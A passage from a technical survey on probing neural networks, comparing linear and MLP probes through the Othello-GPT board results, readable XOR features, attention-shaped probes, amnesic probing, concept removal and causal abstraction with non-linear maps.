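The ratio was above 0.95 in 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter. The linear–MLP gap must be small for those 42, and showing this doesn't require training an MLP probe. In the other 21, the model has either lost the information or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read. An MLP probe could help distinguish the two. The method works only when the best achievable prediction is known, which it rarely is for natural language.

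### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known large gap between the two families comes from a network trained on Othello games. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from randomly generated games. They trained it only to predict a legal next move, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to do this almost perfectly, so they asked whether its hidden states contained the state of the board.

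"Emergent World Representations" (Li et al., 2023) trained probes on the hidden layers of Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal Othello moves, to classify each board square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. MLP probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The paper concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly.

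A probe that could tell which squares were empty but could only guess the colour of the rest would have an error rate of about 25%, because about half the board is occupied at an average point in a game and guessing is wrong on half of those squares. The linear probes did only slightly better than this, so nearly all their difficulty was with colour rather than occupancy.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found the reason. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached about 99% accuracy in the later layers.

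This encoding suits the task because the rules of Othello are the same for both players. The legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on their colour. A network that uses "mine" and "yours" can therefore apply the same computation on every turn, whereas one that used black and white would need to treat the two players' turns differently.

A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is:

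| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

The colour is the exclusive or of the owner and the turn, as in the two-bit example, so a linear probe can't compute it from them. An MLP probe can, if it can also decode whose turn it is. The number of moves so far almost always determines this, because the players normally alternate, and a transformer receives each move's position in the sequence along with the move.

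A linear probe can also decode colour when the data is restricted to one player's turns, because "mine" always means black on Black's turns and white on White's. In an earlier blog post, Nanda described training separate linear probes on Black's turns and White's turns. Each worked well on its own half of the data and worse than guessing on the other, because the direction that meant "black" in one half meant "white" in the other. When a probe is trained on all the turns, these opposite directions cancel out.

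The large gap for colour was real, but the network's map of the board was not irreducibly non-linear. The two sets of labels contain the same information for an unrestricted decoder that knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can decode one set almost perfectly and recover little of the other. Whether the map appeared linear therefore depended on whether the researchers chose the labels that the network used.

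Researchers can try the same test elsewhere when an MLP probe is much better than a linear one. They split the data by a second property, such as the speaker or the tense of the sentence, and train a linear probe on each part. If these probes are accurate but point in opposite directions, the original label is probably an exclusive or of the second property and something simpler. The right second property is hard to find in a language model because there are many more candidates than in Othello, where whose turn it is was a natural choice.

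### When a linear probe can read an exclusive or

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) describes linear probes trained on Llama 2 models to predict the exclusive or of two seemingly unrelated properties, such as whether a statement is true and whether an irrelevant feature is present in the prompt. The probes often did much better than chance, even though the models had no obvious use for the combination. This is evidence against generalizing the Othello result to every exclusive or that a network has no reason to compute.

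Geometry can explain why a linear probe decodes the exclusive or, even if the model has no mechanism specifically for computing it. In the two-bit example, the four combinations lie at the corners of a square. More generally, if each property adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, the four combinations form a parallelogram. Its corners lie in a single plane, and no linear probe can separate one diagonal pair from the other. But if one corner is even slightly outside the plane, the four points form a pyramid with a triangular base, and a linear probe can separate them into any two groups.

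For example, suppose the corners are at $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,\varepsilon)$. The score

$$x + y - \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\,z$$

is 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is exactly the exclusive or. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the larger the weight on $z$ has to be. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the weight is 20, so a random variation of only 0.025 in $z$ is enough to change the score from 0 to 0.5. Whether a linear probe succeeds in practice therefore depends on how far the corner is from the plane relative to the variation among hidden states. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and small displacements in many of them can add up to a reliable signal.

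Several things could push a corner out of the plane. The non-linear units in each layer could do so as a by-product of computing something else. A unit that responds only when both properties are present is enough, because the exclusive or is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. Such a unit may also be useful in itself, for instance if a language model needs to detect that a sentence is both a question and in French. A property's direction might also vary slightly with context. If the difference between the averages for true and false statements is not quite the same in French and English, the four averages don't form a parallelogram, and the exclusive or of truth and language becomes linearly readable.

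If the model computes many combinations because they help it predict text, then a linearly readable exclusive-or could be one of the model's features. If the displacement is a by-product, the probe has found a pattern that the model may never use. A linear probe's accuracy is the same in both cases. Lee and Kondor's linear probe failed on the exclusive-or of two bits because their affine map kept the four corners in a plane, which real networks don't necessarily do.

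The Othello network is a counterexample to the idea that every exclusive or of two linearly readable properties is itself linearly readable. A disc's colour is the exclusive or of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move. Linear probes can read whether the disc belongs to that player, and the turn should be easy to read too, but the probes predicted colour barely better than chance. One possible reason is that the network has only 512 coordinates per hidden state and would need a separate exclusive or for every square. Another is that the network had no use for the players' colours. Neither explains why some combinations that seem equally useless are readable in a language model, which is much larger and trained on far more varied data.

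### Making the comparison fair

A comparison is most informative when the two probes differ only in the MLP's hidden layer. They should have the same loss, training examples and scaling of the coordinates. Each family should get its own search over penalties, learning rates and stopping times, with a similar budget, because a setting that suits one may not suit the other. Using the linear probe's score to choose which layer of the model to probe favours the linear probe, and this may have happened in the medical study. The comparison should also include MLPs of several widths, especially if there are more classes than hidden units.

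One design removes much of the ambiguity about training. The researcher first trains a linear probe, then adds a hidden layer alongside it:

$$\text{softmax}\big(Ah + b + W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1h + b_1)\big)$$

Training starts from the linear probe's $A$ and $b$, with $W_2$ set to zero, so the combined probe initially makes the same predictions as the linear probe. If the researcher keeps the version with the lowest validation loss, including the starting one, the combined probe's validation loss can't be higher than the linear probe's. The combined probe can also represent every linear probe, however few hidden units it has, so it avoids the rank limit. Any improvement on the test set comes either from the hidden layer or from further training of the linear part. Training the linear probe alone for the same number of additional steps would separate these two effects.

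When an ordinary MLP probe performs worse than a linear probe, their training losses can help explain the negative gap. If the MLP's training loss is higher, it was too narrow or didn't train for long enough. If its training loss is lower but its test loss is higher, it has overfitted, and more examples or a stronger regularization penalty should help. A negative gap in selectivity requires checking both probes' accuracies on both the real and control tasks, because the MLP may be better at both but improve more on the control task.

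A near-zero performance gap between linear and MLP probes is more convincing if it persists as the training set grows. An MLP probe may need many more examples than a linear one to learn a curved boundary, so an advantage that is clear at 80,000 examples can be undetectable at 800. If the gap remains small with enough data and careful tuning, the property is probably about as accessible to a linear probe as to a small MLP. A larger probe could still decode information that both miss.

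When the gap is positive, testing on word types absent from training can help to rule out memorisation. This isn't possible for lemmas, since a probe can't predict a lemma it has never seen, but a researcher could test the probe on new forms of familiar lemmas. A better-trained linear probe is also worth trying before concluding that the encoding is non-linear, particularly if the original used ridge regression.

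Interpreting a small gap also requires an estimate of its sampling error. The difference in accuracy comes only from examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. Suppose that in a test set of 2,000 words, only the MLP probe is right on 60 and only the linear probe is right on 50. The gap is 0.5 percentage points, but its standard error is about $\sqrt{110}/2{,}000$, or 0.52 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no difference. The uncertainty is larger if many of the examples repeat the same words or come from the same few speakers, because errors on them tend to occur together.

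## Whether the model can read, and does use, what a probe finds

A probe is separate from the model, so its score doesn't show what the model does with a property. If a linear probe decodes the tense of a sentence from layer 5 of a translation system, the score directly supports only the claim that a probe can decode tense there. It doesn't establish that a later part of the system could decode tense, or that the translation depends on it, meaning that the output would change if layer 5 no longer contained tense. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed that a model's output depends on the properties a probe can decode.

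### A linear probe as a stand-in for the next layer

The usual argument for the second claim is that a linear probe resembles whatever reads the hidden state next. This argument comes from neuroscience, where researchers trained decoders on brain recordings before anyone probed artificial networks. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, describe a problem neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could recognise objects from retinal activity, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects. Many neuroscientists therefore use only linear decoders, which they argue best represent how a downstream brain region reads its input.

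In a transformer, a linear probe is quite similar to the parts of the model that take the hidden state as input. Each layer rescales the hidden state and then multiplies it by matrices, both in attention, which moves information between tokens, and in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. If some weighted sum of the coordinates gives the tense, a unit in the next layer could compute nearly the same sum. The model's output layer is a linear classifier over the vocabulary, so a linear probe on that layer's input has exactly the same form.

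But a layer does more than multiply by a matrix. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most layer-to-layer steps are non-linear, so a linear probe can miss information that the next layer could use. A transformer's feed-forward block is a network with one hidden layer, often of several thousand units, and two of those units would be enough to compute the exclusive or in the two-bit example. An MLP probe therefore models the whole block better than a linear probe does, though a linear probe is the better model of the block's first step. However, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that an unconstrained decoder may perform computations that no downstream region does.

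In 2021, Ivanova and colleagues wrote that it was speculation that simple probes tend to find the properties that affect the output, and that nobody had tested this systematically.

### A probe with the form of an attention head

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the hidden states. The usable information for that probe family is then the most that the component could extract with any setting of its weights. Under this principle, the probe for the output layer is linear. If a component could compute anything, its probe would be the unrestricted reader that mutual information assumes.

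They applied it to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that receive several tokens at once. A head scores each pair of words with

$$\alpha_{ij} = (Kh_i)^\top (Qh_j)$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are matrices, and a softmax turns each word's scores into attention weights. The score equals $h_i^\top (K^\top Q) h_j$, so it has the form of Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe, except that the sizes of $K$ and $Q$ limit its rank. The attentional probe learns its own $K$ and $Q$ from sentences with known syntax trees. To get the probability of a tree, it multiplies the weights of the tree's edges and divides by the total of such products over all possible trees. (An efficient algorithm finds this total without listing the trees.)

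Pimentel and colleagues estimate that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. At the best layer, the probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, or 90%, 89% and 82% of the total. These percentages are approximate because the total is an estimate from a deep network. Multilingual BERT showed similar trends in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. An untrained transformer did not, so training must have put the trees into a form that a head can read.

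Setting $K = Q$ gives a symmetric score, as in the structural probe, and the best such probe for English recovered only 23 bits. Earlier work with symmetric probes had probably underestimated what an attention head could read.

Finally, they compared the attention weights of BERT's own, unmodified heads with syntax trees, and no head's weights strongly resembled the trees. A head in BERT could therefore read most of the tree, but no single head seems to do so. Several heads might each handle some of the relations, so whether BERT uses the tree remains open.

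The principle doesn't determine which component of the model a probe should copy. An attentional probe copies one head in one layer, and a probe that copied all the layers above that layer could extract far more. A low score for an attentional probe would therefore only show a limit on what a single head can extract in one step.

### A theory of why linear readouts work

Linear probes succeed often enough that some researchers have looked for a reason in the architecture. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) consider transformers that process text from left to right. They assume that each layer adds its output to the hidden state and that the same weights apply at every position. They also assume that the output layer reads the hidden state linearly and that, once the attention weights are fixed, so does the part of an attention head that carries information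 from one token to another.

They call a property communicable if it takes the same value in several contexts and a linear component can recover it. They prove that the part of the hidden state carrying a communicable property lies in the same subspace in every context. For example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should share a direction.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. If one weighted sum $w \cdot h$ recovers the property in every context, then contexts with the same value must agree along $w$, and this is nearly the whole proof. The definition of "communicable" already includes linear decodability, so the theorem describes what follows when a linear probe succeeds but doesn't explain why one should. A second argument better explains why. Models have far more words in their vocabulary than coordinates in their hidden states, so the words must share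 directions, and sharing causes little interference if each context involves only a few properties. This is a plausible reason for linear structure in properties that help the output layer choose a word, but it gives little reason to expect such structure in properties that only a feed-forward block reads.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear output layer. The MLP was right about 95% of the time on validation data, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was right about 20% of the time (chance is about 1%). With some other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. If the output layer had been linear, it would itself have been a successful linear probe in any network that solved the task. The experiment illustrates the architectural bottleneck principle,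 since the MLP let the network use information that a linear probe mostly couldn't decode.

Another test used the hidden state for a word such as "France" as a ready-made probe for sentences that describe France without naming it. In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head correctly classified 83.0% of descriptions of five countries and 52.4% of sentences expressing six emotions. In GPT-2 Small, the figures were 37.6% for countries, where guessing would get 20%, and 17.4% for emotions, where guessing would get 16.7%. GPT-2's output probabilities picked the right emotion 49.8% of the time, so the model had some information about emotions that the test missed. GPT-2 meets the same architectural assumptions as Llama, so the architecture alone doesn't seem to guarantee the predicted directions. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not cover properties that act through non-linear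 steps, such as those that determine which tokens an attention head attends to.

### Properties that the task did not need

A model can store a property in a readable form and never use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of encoders only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer, and another set on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units to predict tense, using separate data, and tested it on target verbs that did not appear in its training set.

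With an LSTM whose states were averaged, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary pairs. Other versions of the experiment held the number of the subject or the object constant. Across all four encoders and three properties, accuracy never differed by more than 2.7 points between the two kinds of training.

Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors that the encoders started with. When the same LSTM started from random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

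In a second experiment, an LSTM compared two strings of letters, and the right answer depended only on whether both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the LSTM had fewer units. Apparently, a network with spare capacity retains information that its task doesn't require.

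These results show that a probe can decode a property that the model doesn't need. They are weaker evidence that needing a property makes no difference to how easily it can be decoded, because nobody knows how much the ordinary pairs depend on tense. If they hardly depend on it, we should expect equal scores. Also, the automatic rules used to sort the sentences agreed with the probing dataset's tense labels 89.4% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained.

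### Removing what the probe finds

A direct test of the third claim is to remove the property and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT's word predictions. They trained a linear probe and then deleted the direction that it used from every hidden state. For a single direction $w$, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

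After one direction is removed, a new linear probe may still find the property along another, so the researchers kept training probes and removing the directions they found until a new probe scored within one point of the majority-class baseline. They then passed the altered hidden states to the model's output matrix. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows the results for the last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version it could see the word it had to predict.

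| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority class | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
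| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a linear probe can decode but the output layer doesn't need. Removing them slightly improved the predictions, though earlier layers may still have used them. Removing parts of speech damaged the predictions far more than the random control did.

The evidence that BERT uses dependency labels is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. Deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions ruins its predictions whichever directions are deleted. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does, accuracy fell to 4.7% whether they removed the dependency-label directions or random ones. By their own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

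They also report almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance (about 0.09 in absolute value), but this result depends on using raw accuracy. Named entities have the highest accuracy in the table but are only 7.4 points above the majority baseline. If we rank the properties by their margin over that baseline, the correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77. Neither correlation means much, because there are only six properties and the number of directions removed differs so much between them. The individual result for phrase boundaries is more convincing than either correlation.

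Belinkov contrasts this study with earlier work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's hidden states. The adjustment improved the model's performance on examples designed to test subject-verb agreement, and the researchers concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Both conclusions can be true, since some decodable properties may affect the output while others do not.

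Linear removal also leaves much of the information about a property in place. Elazar and colleagues removed the 12-tag part of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn and trained new linear probes on the layers above. Those probes scored only 5.7 to 12.7 points lower than usual, so the later layers had mostly rebuilt the tags from what remained. This conflicts with the paper's remark that a model cannot use information if a probe for it performs at chance. Later layers may still decode a property non-linearly when a linear probe performs at chance, so removing the property from a middle layer might leave the output unchanged.

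A causal effect also doesn't show where in the model a property is processed. Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part of speech from an early layer would harm the model even if it didn't process parts of speech until several layers later.

### How removal can damage something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the directions a probe finds often capture other information besides the property being probed. Suppose a model judges whether a review is positive, and its hidden state has one coordinate for tense and one for sentiment.

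| Tense | Sentiment | Hidden state | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Positive | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Past | Negative | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Present | Negative | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Present | Positive | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first coordinate alone separates the tenses perfectly, and the points closest to the boundary are at a distance of 1. But a probe that adds the two coordinates puts every point at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$. A training method that maximizes the margin will therefore produce the direction (1, 1), which mixes tense with sentiment.

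Suppose the model's sentiment classifier uses only the second coordinate. It classifies all four reviews correctly before the removal but can only guess on two of them afterwards. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly take this drop in accuracy as a sign that the classifier used tense.

Elazar and colleagues had a second control for such cases. They gave the model the correct value of the removed property, retrained the final step, and treated full recovery as evidence that the removal had been specific. This test would be misleading here, because adding half a point to the second coordinate for past tense and subtracting half a point for present tense restores perfect accuracy. The random control wouldn't help either if the hidden state had hundreds of other coordinates, because removing a random direction would then barely affect sentiment.

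Kumar and colleagues prove that a widest-margin probe will also use other features whenever those features match the property's labels on the points nearest the boundary, even if the property's own coordinates are enough for perfect accuracy. (Logistic regression approaches the widest margin if it trains for long enough on separable data.) They also trained classifiers only on examples where a property had a single value, so the classifiers did not use that property. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was whether the second sentence contained a negation word. Repeated removal reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were at all correlated in the data used for removal. In a synthetic dataset where the task and property labels agreed 80% of the time, stopping removal when accuracy began to fall would have left the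 classifier more dependent on the property than it was at the start.

This criticism weakens the positive results of amnesic probing more than the negative ones. A loss of accuracy after removing parts of speech could come from other features removed along with them. If a removal deletes more than the intended property and the predictions still get no worse, as with phrase boundaries, then the output layer didn't need what was removed.

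### Causal tests with unrestricted maps

Researchers also have to choose a family of functions for causal tests. *Amnesic Probing* used linear removal and expressed hope for non-linear methods in future, but more powerful removal methods raise the same problem as more powerful probes.

One approach compares a network with a simple algorithm for the same task. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this approach. Suppose the algorithm takes four objects, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and reports whether the checks agree. To test whether a network does the same, researchers learn a reversible map, restricted to linear maps in most studies, that transforms the hidden state so that certain coordinates represent the result of the first check. They run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, reverse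 the map and let the network finish. If the first check gave different results for the two inputs, the answer should flip. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would under the same swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs give different hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for left-to-right transformers. Another is that, for every possible answer, some hidden state makes the rest of the network give it. The map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply a hidden state that produces it. The map, rather than the network, then carries out the algorithm,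 much as an expressive probe can learn a task itself.

Their experiments support this. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went home, Tom gave the key to" with the right name. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy to Pythia models with random weights, and also matched it to the smallest trained Pythia models, though none of these models can do the task. In the equality task, earlier work with linear maps had found the first layer easier to match than later ones, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

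The simplest reply is to keep the maps linear, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply then. But the test would then assume that the network stores its intermediate results linearly, which may be false, hence the "dilemma" in the paper's title.

Sutter and colleagues' own experiments suggest a second reply. As the Pythia models trained, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match, so a map's complexity can be informative even when its accuracy is not. Researchers could report both complexity and accuracy, as some do for probes. They would still need a measure of complexity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade it off against accuracy. Requiring the map to work on new kinds of input would also rule out maps that merely memorise, but not a map that has learned the algorithm.

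### What each probing result supports

When a linear probe succeeds on held-out data, with controls for memorisation, the result supports the first claim and usually the second, because any component that starts by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix could compute roughly the same weighted sum. The third claim, that the model uses the property, needs a separate causal test, because a linear probe can also succeed on a property the model doesn't depend on, such as a linearly readable exclusive-or that arose as a by-product.

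If only the MLP probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but the output layer could not read it directly. A feed-forward block of similar size to the probe could probably compute it. The model may use the property, as the network with the MLP output layer did, or it may use the simpler features from which the probe computed it, as the Othello network did.

If both probes fail, the result neither supports nor refutes any of the three claims. It is evidence that similar readers would fail too, provided that both probes had enough data and trained properly. A later layer may still be able to read what they missed, because the model has usually trained on far more text than the probes, and attention can combine several tokens when a probe sees only one.
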